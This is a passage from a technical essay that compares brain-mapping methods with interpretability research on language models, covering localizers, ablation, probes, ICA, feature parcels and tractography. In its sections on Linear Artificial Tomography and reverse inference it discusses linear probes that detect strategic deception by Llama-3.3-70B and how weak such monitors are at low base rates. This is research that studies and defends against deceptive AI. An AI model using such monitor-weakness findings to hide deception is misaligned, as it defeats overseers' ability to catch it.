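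The outlier argument has a gap, though. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 scales the top and bottom of the t formula equally, so t doesn't change. An outlier reaches the top 1% only if the difference between its average activations for sentences and non-words is large relative to the variation in those activations. Some outliers may well meet this condition, since non-words break into unusual tokens and AlKhamissi and colleagues cut every stimulus to 12 tokens, which would often stop a string of non-words partway through. A direct test would be to ablate only the outliers in the selected set, and then only the other selected units. If the first ablation does nearly all the damage, Hanna and colleagues are right.

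They also object to setting activations to zero, because many units are rarely at zero in normal use and the later layers may receive a combination of values that never occurred in training. Replacing an activation with one from another input is less disruptive.

### A larger test of theory of mind

Ten stories per set is very few for ranking 131,072 units. The unit in the earlier example, with averages of 1.2 and 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5, has a t of 6.6 with 240 stimuli per set but only 1.3 with ten. Even if no unit distinguished the two sets, about 1,300 units would have a t above 2.55 by chance. The units selected with ten stories per set can therefore be mostly false positives.

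Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used GPT-5 to write 100 stimuli per condition, modelled on stories from earlier brain studies. Some pairs of target and control stimuli differ only in the question about the story. In one story, Nora intends to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch records her offer as 1 euro and Ben rejects it. The target question asks what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question asks how much money Ben now has. Because the story is the same, a difference in activation is much less likely to come from vocabulary or length.

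They built eight localizers from this material and applied them to 20 models. They kept only units with a statistically significant difference, up to 1% of the total, and ranked them by the absolute value of t. As a control, they ablated an equal number of units with t closest to zero. They wanted to know whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which means understanding irony, hints and other meanings that depend on context.

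Averaged over all models and localizers, ablating the selected units reduced accuracy on both kinds of task by slightly more than the control ablation did. The estimated effect on theory of mind was 0.25, only 0.06 more than the control. If these figures are on the log-odds scale that such statistical models normally use, a model that scored 70% intact would score about 64.5% without the selected units and 66% without the control units. Zeroing a control set of the same size therefore produced about three quarters of the effect. When Tsvilodub and colleagues analysed the eight localizers separately, ablation had a larger effect than the control for only three. Two of these were built from the same stories about beliefs and desires, and the third from the economic games.

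The ablations also hurt entity tracking, the ability to keep track of where objects are, about as much as they hurt theory of mind. In a typical false-belief story, someone moves an object while another person is away, so a model has to track the object before it can work out what anyone believes about it. The localizer may have partly picked out this more basic skill.

### Why the results differ

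| Study | Units and selection | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues, language | Residual stream, top 1% by t, 240 stimuli per set | Random units | Large extra damage in all 10 models |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues, other localizers | Same, with 10 stories or 100 sums per set | Random units | Extra damage in 4 models for theory of mind and 3 for arithmetic |
| Jamaa and colleagues | Same stories and sums | Random units and units with the most negative t | No significant extra damage |
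| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Residual stream, up to 1% by absolute t, 100 stimuli per condition | Units with t nearest zero | Small extra damage overall, from 3 of 8 localizers |

The number of stimuli explains some of this. The language localizer had 240 examples per set and a very broad contrast between text and gibberish. The theory-of-mind contrast is much subtler, and the first two studies used only ten examples for it. With more stimuli, the result was clearer but still weak, so a noisy ranking can't be the whole explanation. The controls also differ. Units with a t-value near zero are a fairer baseline than units at the negative end, which carry as much information about the contrast as units at the positive end.

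A more basic problem is that a t-test measures how well a unit's activation distinguishes two sets of inputs, which isn't the same as how much the output depends on it. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, chose units by their estimated effect on the output instead. They wrote pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. If a is a unit's activation on the first problem, a′ its activation on the second, and m the model's preference for the first answer over the second, the estimated effect of swapping the activation is

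(a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a.

The first factor is a contrast like the localizer's. The second, the gradient, measures how sensitive the answer is to that unit. A unit whose activity falls from 0.8 to 0.3 with a gradient of 2 has an estimated effect of −1. A unit with a far larger change but a gradient of zero has no estimated effect, although a localizer would rank it highly. This method, called attribution patching, scores every unit for a pair of problems using two runs of the model and one backward pass.

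Han and colleagues applied this to the MLP units of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they took the top 0.1% of units and replaced their activations with those from the alternative problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in the same area and 2.5 points on tasks in other areas. Ablating the language units lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point in other areas. Outliers can't easily explain that result, because a model that had broken down would fail in every area. Ablating the social reasoning units had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy by 7.9 points within the area and 2.0 points outside it.

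The choice of units probably matters too. The three localizer studies all tested coordinates of the residual stream. The network applies a nonlinear function to each MLP unit individually, but not to these coordinates. A feature spread equally across all 4,096 coordinates changes each one by only 1/64 of its total strength, so testing one coordinate at a time could easily miss it.

Experiments on language identity support the distinction between activity and importance. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that a unit can be very active for a language without having much effect on the model's predictions. The researchers multiplied each unit's activation by its gradient to find units that mattered for Chinese or English. Ablating the Chinese units hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models tested. The English units were less reliable, but when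 the two results were combined, ablation hurt the targeted language more than the other in every model.

Even studies that use causal methods disagree about how neatly tasks group together. Hanna and colleagues traced the connections that five smaller models needed for ten tasks. They measured overlap as the number of connections two tasks shared divided by the number that either task used. The median overlap was 0.15 between two grammar or vocabulary tasks, and 0.11 between one of these tasks and a task involving facts or reasoning. Yet the connections for one grammar or vocabulary task could perform another such task better than a reasoning task. Han and colleagues studied individual MLP units in larger models and found an overlap of 12.9% between tasks in the same area and 3.0% between tasks in different areas. They also found that GPT-2, which failed their reasoning tasks, separated language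 from everything else but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. The divisions may therefore appear only in models that are good enough at the tasks.

The localizer therefore has a limited use in networks. Researchers can apply it to any two sets of text, even when there is no right answer to measure, and get a list of units worth testing. When the task does have a measurable answer, attribution patching gives a better list with little more computation.

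### Decoding: from voxel patterns to probes

A localizer tests one unit at a time, so it misses information that exists only in a combination of units. Suppose two voxels share a trial-to-trial fluctuation n with a standard deviation of 1. When a person sees a face, the first voxel's activity is n + 0.1 and the second's is n − 0.1. When the person sees a house, the first is n − 0.1 and the second is n + 0.1. Either voxel alone barely distinguishes faces from houses, because the difference of 0.2 is small compared with the fluctuation. But subtracting the second from the first cancels n and gives +0.2 for every face and −0.2 for every house.

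Neuroscientists train classifiers on patterns of activity across many voxels, a method called multivoxel pattern analysis. Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, used these patterns to tell which category of object a person was looking at. They could still do so after removing the voxels that responded most to that category, which are the only ones a localizer would have kept.

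The network counterpart is the probe. If h is the list of activations in one layer, a simple probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and p is the estimated probability that the input has some property, such as being in the past tense. Training adjusts w and b on labelled examples while the network itself stays fixed. By fitting a separate probe at each layer, a researcher can find out where in the network a property first becomes readable.

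Testing on new examples is even more important for probes than for voxel classifiers. A probe on 4,096 activations can fit any labels on almost any set of up to 4,097 examples, so perfect accuracy on a few hundred training sentences is not evidence that the activations encode the labels.

Researchers can also ablate the units that carry the decoded property to test whether the network needs them. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) used a statistical test to select the neurons in Llama-3 most informative about parts of speech. Ablating these neurons changed the part-of-speech tag for 46.3% of verbs and 22.3% of nouns, compared with 4.5% and 4.9% for random neurons. A comparison with equally active neurons would have been a stricter test.

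### Linear Artificial Tomography

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) explicitly borrowed the idea of a brain scan. They used a method they called Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT) to look for directions in a model's activations that correspond to broad concepts such as truthfulness or to behaviours such as lying.

The researcher first puts a set of statements into a template that asks the model to consider how much of the concept each one contains, and records the activations at the last token. To study a behaviour such as honesty, the researcher instead gives the model the same statement twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. In both cases the next step is to take differences between pairs of activation vectors, dₖ = hₖ⁺ − hₖ⁻, and find the direction along which they vary most:

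v = the unit-length vector that maximises Σₖ (v·dₖ)².

The direction v is the first principal component of the differences between paired activations. When the concept is honesty, the researcher reverses the sign of every second difference, because principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, which would remove what the pairs have in common. The score of a new text x is v·h(x), the projection of its activation vector onto v.

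Using the same statement in both members of a pair is important because subtracting their activations then cancels the content they share. When pairs are random, the covariance of the differences is twice the covariance of the activations, so LAT returns the direction in which the activations vary most, whatever it represents. If each difference between matched pairs is μ + εₖ, where μ is the consistent effect of the instruction and εₖ is everything else, LAT recovers μ as long as its squared length exceeds the variance of εₖ in any other direction. But if μ has length 2 and an unrelated direction has a variance of 9, LAT returns the unrelated direction, since 9 exceeds 2² = 4. Averaging the differences would still recover μ from enough pairs.

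Zou and colleagues tested LAT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The largest Llama 2 chat model chose the right answer about 30% of the time under standard scoring. Choosing the answer with the highest LAT score raised this to nearly 70%, which suggests that the model's activations held information about truth that its answers didn't reflect. Because correlation was not enough to show that the directions LAT found affected behaviour, they also added and removed directions to see whether behaviour changed.

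Later work has kept the contrasting pairs but often dropped the principal component. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of detecting hundreds of concepts in Gemma 2 models. Simply subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it worked clearly better than LAT. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions modelled on Zou and colleagues' set. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in their tests. They still judged this too weak to be a robust defence against deception.

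### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

A probe can decode information from a network's activations even if nothing later in the network uses it. Suppose a layer has two units that both hold 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, and the next layer takes input only from the first. A probe on the second unit always identifies the subject's number correctly, but ablating that unit doesn't change the network's output. Probes sometimes succeed even on networks with random weights.

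Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether the language model BERT relies on the properties that a linear probe can read from its activations. They removed a property, such as part of speech, by deleting the directions that allowed a probe to read it, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. How easily a probe could read a property did not predict how much the model relied on it. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared directions that separate true statements from false ones. The difference between the average activations for true and false statements classified new statements about as well as directions from other kinds of probe, but changing activations along it had more effect on the model's answers.

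### Inferring a process from an active region

If a localizer finds units that respond to false-belief stories, activity in those units while a model negotiates a price does not establish that the model is reasoning about the buyer's beliefs. Inferring a process from activity in this way is what neuroscientists call reverse inference. It requires knowing how likely the process is given the activity, but the localizer measured only how likely the activity is given the process.

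Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, estimated how much the inference is worth for Broca's area, a region long associated with language. In a database of published experiments, 166 of 869 language studies reported activity there, or 19%, and so did 199 of 2,353 other studies, or 8.5%. For someone who starts with even odds that a task involves language, activity in the area raises the probability to

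0.19 / (0.19 + 0.085) ≈ 0.69.

That is useful evidence, but far weaker than the phrase "the language area lit up" would suggest.

In a network, researchers can at least measure how often the units are active when the process is absent, by running as many other inputs as they like. Tsvilodub and colleagues did something similar with ablation when they tested entity tracking, and their result casts doubt on the negotiation example, where the units might be responding to the price.

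The strength of the inference also depends on how common the process is. Suppose a deception probe catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one response in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 responses, the probe would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Fewer than 9% of the flagged responses would be deceptive, so a flag justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that the model lied.

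### Position within a layer

Brain scan analysis benefits greatly from knowing where each voxel is. Analysts can smooth the signal over adjacent voxels, and they trust a cluster of active voxels more than a single one. Neither step makes sense for an ordinary artificial network, whose units have no location, so a bright patch in a picture of a layer's activity has no meaning.

The order of the layers matters because each layer works on the output of those before it. Han and colleagues found that units for all four areas they studied were concentrated in the middle and later layers, but only the language units were also common in the early layers. This is consistent with the model working out the structure of a sentence before reasoning about its content.

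Training can also make a unit's position within a layer meaningful. In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2025) placed the units of each layer on a two-dimensional grid and added a term to the training loss that favors similar responses in nearby units. The trained model developed clusters of units that respond most strongly to similar inputs, somewhat like patches of cortex. In networks without such a term, researchers have to define regions by grouping units that behave similarly, for example units whose activations rise and fall together.

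## fMRI-like maps that group units by shared activity

Grouping units whose activations rise and fall together could reveal regions that no researcher thought to look for, whereas a localizer finds only units that differ on a contrast a researcher has chosen. But a clustering program will divide any data into groups, even random numbers, so researchers need evidence that the groups reflect the network's structure rather than the analysis method.

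### How neuroscientists find functional networks

Neuroscientists start by measuring functional connectivity, the correlations between brain regions' signals during a task or at rest. Regions with strongly correlated signals can form a functional network even if they are far apart.

One way to get from correlations to networks is to cluster the regions, so that each belongs to exactly one group. Another is independent component analysis (ICA), which treats each voxel's signal as a weighted sum of a few hidden sources:

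X = AS.

X has a row for each voxel and a column for each moment. S has a row for each source, and A records how strongly each source contributes to each voxel. The analyst knows only X, and many pairs of A and S would produce it. ICA chooses between them by assuming that the sources are statistically independent. The program first transforms the signals so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Rotating these signals leaves them uncorrelated, so the program then looks for the rotation that takes them furthest from a normal distribution. This works because a mixture of independent signals is usually closer to normal than the signals themselves. Finally, the analyst applies a threshold to each column of A, and the voxels that pass it form the map of one network. A voxel can pass the threshold for several sources, so the networks may overlap.

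The analyst chooses the number of sources to extract and the threshold, so a map of ten networks is not evidence that the brain has ten.

### Independent components of MLP outputs

In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied ICA to three language models, using tokens where fMRI uses time points. Each row of the data matrix X tracked one coordinate of the output that an MLP adds to the residual stream, not a unit inside the MLP. GPT-2 has 768 of these coordinates in each layer, or 9,216 in total.

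To see whether the networks recur, the researchers ran ICA on 100 texts together to get ten templates, then on another 100 texts one at a time. They did this with news, encyclopaedia entries, mathematics and computer code. They counted two networks as the same if the shared units made up more than 20% of all the distinct units in the two networks combined. This is a loose standard, since two networks of 30 units each meet it by sharing 11.

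Across all templates and kinds of text, there were 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and only 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so that ten components are too few and short texts contain too little data to extract more. That may be right, but the larger models would also have few matches if they had no stable networks of this kind. The GPT-2 total also includes repeats, because one template had 208 matches in 100 encyclopaedia texts, so some texts must have produced the same network more than once.

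Recurrence alone can't show that a network matters to the model, so they also masked the units in each component. They used a copy of GPT-2 trained further to sort news articles into topics:

| Masked units | Number of units | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86.1% |
| Component 1 | 37 | 85.4% |
| Component 2 | 21 | 66.4% |
| Component 3 | 57 | 83.9% |
| Component 4 | 29 | 84.4% |
| Component 5 | 36 | 57.5% |
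| Component 6 | 29 | 85.0% |
| Component 7 | 15 | 84.8% |
| Component 8 | 55 | 70.4% |
| Component 9 | 15 | 67.5% |
| Component 10 | 72 | 84.7% |
| All ten components | Under 2% of units | 55.6% |
| Random units | 15% of units | 84.9% |

Masking reveals differences between components that correlation treats alike. Masking any one of four components greatly reduces task performance, while masking any one of the other six, which include the largest, reduces it by at most 2.3 points. Units can therefore have correlated activity even when the task doesn't depend on them.

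The ten components also overlap. Their sizes add up to 366 units, but together they cover only 2% of the 9,216 units, or about 184, so many units must belong to more than one component. The drops from masking each component separately add up to 91 points, but masking all ten together causes a drop of only 31. Much of the effect of masking the four damaging components may therefore come from the same few units.

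Those units could be outliers with unusually large activations, like those Hanna and colleagues suspected behind the language localizer. In Liu and colleagues' version of ICA, the entries of A keep each unit's original scale, so a unit whose activation swings widely passes a threshold more easily. Random masking is a weak control here, as it is for the localizer, because masking a random 15% of units would miss both of two such outliers 72% of the time. Masking units with equally large swings in activation from outside the components would be a better control.

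The results for the larger models are dramatic but harder to interpret. After masking, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored zero on five of seven tests, including one with two possible answers, where guessing would give about 50%. A zero on that test means the model has stopped producing usable answers, so the result can't show what any component does.

Liu and colleagues also did the reverse, masking everything outside the components. With 256 components, which left only 1,281 units, or 14%, GPT-2 sorted news almost as well as before. On a test of whether a sentence answers a question, it came within two points of its original score with 2,111 units, or 23%. GPT-2 can thus do one narrow task without much of its MLP output, but hundreds of overlapping components combined are of little use as a map.

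### Graph probing

Instead of reducing the correlations to a few components, a researcher can use all of them. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, treated the units of one layer as points in a graph and the correlations between them as links. For a text of T tokens, the link between units i and j is

aᵢⱼ = (1/T) Σₖ zᵢₖ zⱼₖ,

where zᵢₖ is unit i's activation at token k after subtracting its average over the text and dividing by its standard deviation. This is the Pearson correlation, and every text gives a new matrix. A layer of GPT-2 has 768 units and therefore 294,528 distinct pairs.

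They then trained probes to predict the model's perplexity on each text from its matrix. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₖ log pₖ),

where pₖ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. With about 10,000 texts per model, a small neural-network probe accounted for 91% of the variation in GPT-2's perplexity on new texts. An equivalent probe on activations accounted for 39%. Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B gave similar results, and the matrices still predicted more than 60% of the variation when Zheng and colleagues kept only 1% of the links.

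The correlation matrices were also better than activations at predicting where a place is and when an artwork appeared. For the location of places in GPT-2, the scores were 65% from correlations and 57% from activations.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the pattern of connections holds much richer information than the activations. But they calculated the correlations from the activations, so the correlations can't contain anything that the full set of activations lacks. In the tests on places and artworks, the activation probe received only an average over the text, which discards the variation from token to token, while the correlations summarise some of it. Giving the probe each unit's variance as well as its average would make the comparison fairer.

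Text length may also help a probe predict perplexity. In a text of T tokens, two unrelated units show a chance correlation of roughly 1/√T, which is about 0.06 for the shortest texts in the experiment (256 tokens) and 0.03 for the longest (1,024). A probe could therefore estimate a text's length from its matrix, and models usually predict better when they have more preceding text. Testing a probe that receives only the length would show how much this contributes.

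The ablations are more informative about the model. Zheng and colleagues looked for hubs, the units with the strongest links to others. In two Qwen2.5 models, nearly 40 of the top 50 hubs were hubs in every text. They then set 1% of the units in a middle layer to zero in five models and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Zeroing random units lowered accuracy by less than 1%, but zeroing hubs lowered it by 45% in the smallest model and 70% in the largest. If these percentages are relative to the original score, a 70% drop would take a model from 80% to 24%, about what guessing gives with four options.

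In the smallest model, 1% of a layer is only nine units. Even if these hubs are again outliers, their large values alone probably don't explain the result. Disabling the units with the highest activations also did serious damage, but less than disabling the hubs.

A graph has regions, and not only hubs, if its points fall into groups that are more densely linked internally than to each other, a property called modularity. Zheng and colleagues write that they have not yet identified modularity in their graphs. Their evidence supports a small set of central units that are active together on all kinds of text, which is closer to a common core than to specialised areas.

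### NeuroCogMap

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for regions among features instead of units. They grouped the features of Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, into 270 parcels. The features came from a published set of sparse autoencoders, which gives 16,384 for each of the model's 26 layers, or 425,984 in total.

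They first drew up a list of 45 abilities from 5,683 papers on language models, together with the datasets used to test them. They ran the model on questions and answers from these datasets and averaged each feature's activation over each sentence of the answer, which gave every feature a profile with one number per sentence.

Next came screening. They dropped features that were active in 3% of the sentences or fewer, and then calculated a selectivity score for the rest:

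G = 1 − mean(|x|)² / mean(x²),

where x is the feature's profile. A feature that has the same activation in a fraction q of sentences and zero elsewhere has G = 1 − q, so one active in 5% scores 0.95 and one active in 80% scores 0.2. They discarded the less selective half. The screening therefore removes both the rarest features and the most general ones. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge would probably never reach the clustering.

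After compressing the profiles, they assigned each feature j to the parcel p with the lowest cost:

J(j, p) = 1 − cos(zⱼ, μₚ) + 0.01 × Σₗ rₚₗ |l − lⱼ|.

Here zⱼ is the feature's compressed profile and μₚ is the parcel's average profile, so the first part of the cost is low when the two have a similar shape. The sum is the average distance in layers between the feature and the parcel's current members, where rₚₗ is the share of members in layer l and lⱼ is the feature's own layer. Parcels can span layers, but this distance adds to the cost. For example, assigning a feature in layer 20 to a parcel that lies entirely in layer 5 adds a penalty of 0.15.

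GPT-OSS-20B, another language model, then wrote a name and description for each parcel from its keywords, the datasets that activated it and up to 50 sentences that activated it strongly. The names included "Contradiction Analysis" and "Country Identification".

Sun and colleagues also estimated links between parcels from the weights. In a sparse autoencoder, each feature has a decoder direction, along which it contributes to the residual stream, and an encoder direction, along which the autoencoder detects it. The link from a feature to one in a later layer is the cosine of the angle between the first feature's decoder direction and the second's encoder direction. The link between two parcels is the average over all pairs of features between them, which can hide strong individual links. If two parcels have 100 features each, and one pair out of 10,000 has a cosine of 0.8 while the rest are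 at zero, the parcels' link is 0.00008. The cosine also doesn't account for how the attention heads and MLPs between the two layers change the signal.

### Testing the parcels and their labels

Sun and colleagues compared the ten sentences that most activated each parcel, using a program that represents each sentence's meaning as a vector. The average similarity was 0.638 within parcels and 0.433 between them. Their test statistic, 36,585, is the largest possible for 270 parcels, so every parcel's sentences were more similar to each other than to those of other parcels. This shows that the parcels respond to recognisable kinds of text, but the test is easy to pass. Sentences from one dataset often share a topic and format, so a parcel that responded only to format would pass too. Running the same test on random groups of features would show how much the clustering contributes.

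Sun and colleagues then used the parcel descriptions for a harder task, predicting activity on 40 held-out datasets. They gave GPT-OSS-20B an example and the ten descriptions closest to it in meaning, and asked how likely each parcel was to be active. On most of the datasets, its answers correlated better with the real activations than those from random clusters, individual neurons or keywords alone. The labels therefore contain information about when a parcel is active, but this doesn't establish what the parcel does. The label "Contradiction Analysis", for example, could predict activity well if the parcel responded to words such as "not" and "never", even if it had no part in working out whether two statements conflict.

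Sun and colleagues tested this by adding all of a parcel's decoder directions to the residual stream and checking whether the model's answers moved closer in meaning to the parcel's description. The answers generally did, but the scoring was generous because it used the best result from several steering strengths for each example and left out answers that didn't change. If steering had no relation to the description and each of four strengths had an independent 50% chance of moving the answer closer, 94% of examples would still succeed at at least one strength.

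They also suppressed parcels that they had linked to a particular ability. This reduced the probability of correct answers on tests of that ability more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. This is some evidence of specialisation, but it is weaker than it looks because they had chosen the links partly by measuring the effects of similar interventions. Their suppression is also harsher than ablation, because it subtracts the highest activation they had observed for each feature, whatever its current value. If a feature is at 2 and its maximum is 10, the subtraction pushes the residual stream to roughly −8 along the feature's direction, whereas ablation would set it to 0.

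Finally, Sun and colleagues looked for the same parcels in Gemma2-9B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B. They paired parcels by their descriptions and tested whether one parcel's activity predicted the other's on new sentences. Prediction was better for matched pairs than for random pairs. Since the matching used descriptions and the test used activity, this is reasonable evidence that different models respond to similar kinds of text. Matched parcels also had more similar meanings than random pairs, but matching them by description nearly guaranteed that.

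### How much depends on the analysis

The number 270 comes from a formula. Sun and colleagues tried every multiple of ten from 10 to 300 and scored each with

C = 0.4 × Gap + 0.3 × Q + 0.3 × (1 − R).

Gap measures how much tighter the clusters are than clusters in data without any real groups. Q is the quality of a language model's descriptions of the parcels, and R is how much those descriptions repeat each other. Both depend on a language model's judgement, and together they make up 60% of the score. Sun and colleagues rescaled each part using its lowest and highest values among the candidates, so extending the range of candidates to 500 could change the winner. They present 270 as a convenient level of detail, and it should not be read as the number of regions in Gemma2-2B. They checked 16 variations of the clustering settings, changing only the amount of compression and the number of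 iterations, and did not vary the autoencoder, the texts or the screening.

The choice of basis, the set of directions the analyst treats as units, can create or remove correlations. Suppose two features f₁ and f₂ are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1, and a network stores them in two units as u = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and v = (f₁ − f₂)/√2. The units' covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 and each has a variance of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, so their correlation is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, even though the features are uncorrelated. Liu and colleagues used MLP outputs, Zheng and colleagues used the coordinates of one layer's output, and Sun and colleagues used features, so there is no reason to expect their maps to agree. A different autoencoder would also give different features to cluster.

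Correlations also depend on the texts. If two units average 1 on computer code and 0 on prose, each with independent noise of variance 0.25, their correlation is 0.5 across an equal mixture of code and prose but zero within code alone. NeuroCogMap's texts come from tests of 45 abilities, so its parcels may partly reproduce the differences between those tests. In graph probing, however, the choice of subject made little difference. The average matrices for ten academic subjects in Qwen2.5-0.5B all correlated above 0.9 with each other. Mathematics, physics and engineering were the most alike, with correlations over 0.98, and each correlated below 0.95 with law.

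A more direct test of localisation gave a negative result. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) grouped blocks of weights, called modules, instead of activations. They removed weights from three Llama-family models to estimate which modules mattered for each dataset, and linked the datasets to skills such as memory and social understanding. They then used an algorithm to search for communities of modules that mattered for similar skills, and communities of skills that relied on similar modules.

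Each community of modules had its own mixture of skills, but the communities of skills did not match the categories that psychologists use. Bhandari and colleagues then trained the models further, changing either the community that matched a set of skills, an equal number of random modules, or everything. Training the matching community changed its weights the most, but gave no clear gain in accuracy over training random modules. Training everything worked best. If each skill had its own region, training that region should have helped more. This is evidence against assigning a skill to a single community, but it isn't conclusive, because the best place to learn something new may differ from the place where a model already does it.

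The evidence for shared patterns of activity is much stronger than the evidence for natural boundaries between regions. To show that a boundary is real, researchers would have to find it again using different texts and a different dictionary of features, and also run the usual checks on retrained and untrained copies of the network.

### Uses of a coarse map

A map can be useful even if its boundaries are arbitrary. A map with 270 parcels is small enough for a person to read, and it allows comparisons between models whose units don't correspond one to one. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, trained encoders to match the correlation matrices that two models produced for the same text. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect matching, the pair of Qwen2.5 and its predecessor Qwen1.5 scored 96, and the pair of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 scored 91. Such a score could help identify related models,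 though it shows only that they respond to texts in related ways.

Coarse maps can also show that failures with the same name differ inside the model. Sun and colleagues compared true and false answers to misconception questions from TruthfulQA and plain factual questions from NQ-Open. The Country Identification parcel was more active in false answers on TruthfulQA, by 39.3 on their activation scale, but more active in true answers on NQ-Open, by 39.7. They infer that the model fails to check misleading associations on TruthfulQA and fails to coordinate its recall of facts on NQ-Open. This is plausible, but the comparison alone can't confirm it, because the parcel may simply respond to the country names that appear in different answers. Because the difference reverses between the two sets, high activity in this parcel isn't a general sign of a false answer.

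They built detectors from differences like these and scored them by how often each ranked a failed response above a good one, with 0.5 being chance. For false answers, the detectors averaged 0.68 in Gemma2-2B and 0.84 in Gemma2-9B-IT across six datasets, better than an ordinary probe on the model's activations. For socially biased answers in Gemma2-2B, the detector scored 1.000 and the ordinary probe 0.999, so the parcels added almost nothing. They trained and tested each detector on the same dataset, so it is unclear whether a detector would work on a different dataset.

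Steering the parcels changed some behaviors much more than others. In Gemma2-2B, refusals of harmful requests rose from 38.3% to 98.6% on one test. A model that refused everything would also score 100% on that test, so the steered model needs to be tested on harmless requests too. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, fell by only about two percentage points.

A coarse map doesn't show how a model computes its answer. Averaging over a sentence removes the order in which features became active, and averaging over a parcel removes the differences between its members. If a model answers "37 + 48 =" correctly, a map can show that an arithmetic parcel was active, but not whether the model carried the one or recalled the sum, since both methods could activate the same parcels. Researchers have to follow individual signals from one layer to the next to find out which method the model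 used.

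## Tractography-like tracing of connections

To follow a signal from one layer to the next, researchers need to know how the parts connect. An artificial network's weights specify these connections exactly, but brain research has found problems with wiring maps that better measurement doesn't solve.

### False paths in brain scans

Nobody has a complete map of the pathways in a human brain, so for years researchers couldn't tell how many of the paths tractography produced were false. Maier-Hein, Neher and colleagues (2017), in *The challenge of mapping the human connectome based on diffusion tractography*, built a test with a known answer. A radiologist picked out 25 major bundles from a detailed scan of one person, and the researchers simulated the images a scanner would produce from a brain with only those bundles. Twenty research groups then submitted 96 reconstructions.

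The average reconstruction found 21 of the 25 real bundles and 88 that didn't exist. It recovered only 36% of a real bundle's volume. Methods that recovered more of a bundle usually also extended further outside it.

Agreement between groups did little to rule out false bundles, since forty-one of them appeared in most of the submissions. Some of these resembled pathways that anatomists have described or debated in real brains. Tractography can therefore produce such pathways when they aren't there, though they may still exist in real brains.

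Better scanners would remove only some of tractography's errors. When Maier-Hein and colleagues gave two tracking programs the exact fibre direction at every point, the programs recovered 76% of the bundles' volume but still produced an average of 102 false bundles.

The fibre directions within voxels don't determine a route. Suppose three bundles enter a narrow passage, run side by side and then separate. A tracing program that enters along one bundle can leave along any of the three, so it can draw nine routes, of which only three are real. *Prevalence of white matter pathways coming into a single white matter voxel* estimates that 50% to 70% of the separate fibre directions found within voxels carry more than one bundle.

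Renauld, Poulin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation for systematic analysis of transformers and RNNs for tractography*, tried to supply the missing information by training neural networks to do the tracing. The networks base each step on the whole path so far, so they can learn what shapes real bundles tend to have. The researchers report the best performance yet on the simulated brain from the 2017 test. But each step starts from the network's previous output, so small errors build up and the path can drift away from anything in the training data.

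### The wiring diagram of a worm

Biologists had a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* but, as He and colleagues noted, still couldn't derive the worm's behaviour from it. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* had suggested that such a diagram is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how far the diagram falls short. They used optogenetics to activate one neuron at a time and recorded calcium levels, which rise with activity, in the other neurons of the head. In 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, showed a response reliable enough to pass their strict statistical test.

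Those responses often did not match the wiring. A large share of the directly connected pairs showed no response, while some neurons responded strongly to others despite being barely linked to them in the diagram. Because signals can also take indirect routes, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network from its diagram. The simulation predicted the sizes of the responses less accurately than guessing the average for every pair would have. They then adjusted the strength and sign of every known connection to fit the measurements, without adding new connections. This improved the predictions, but they were still poor.

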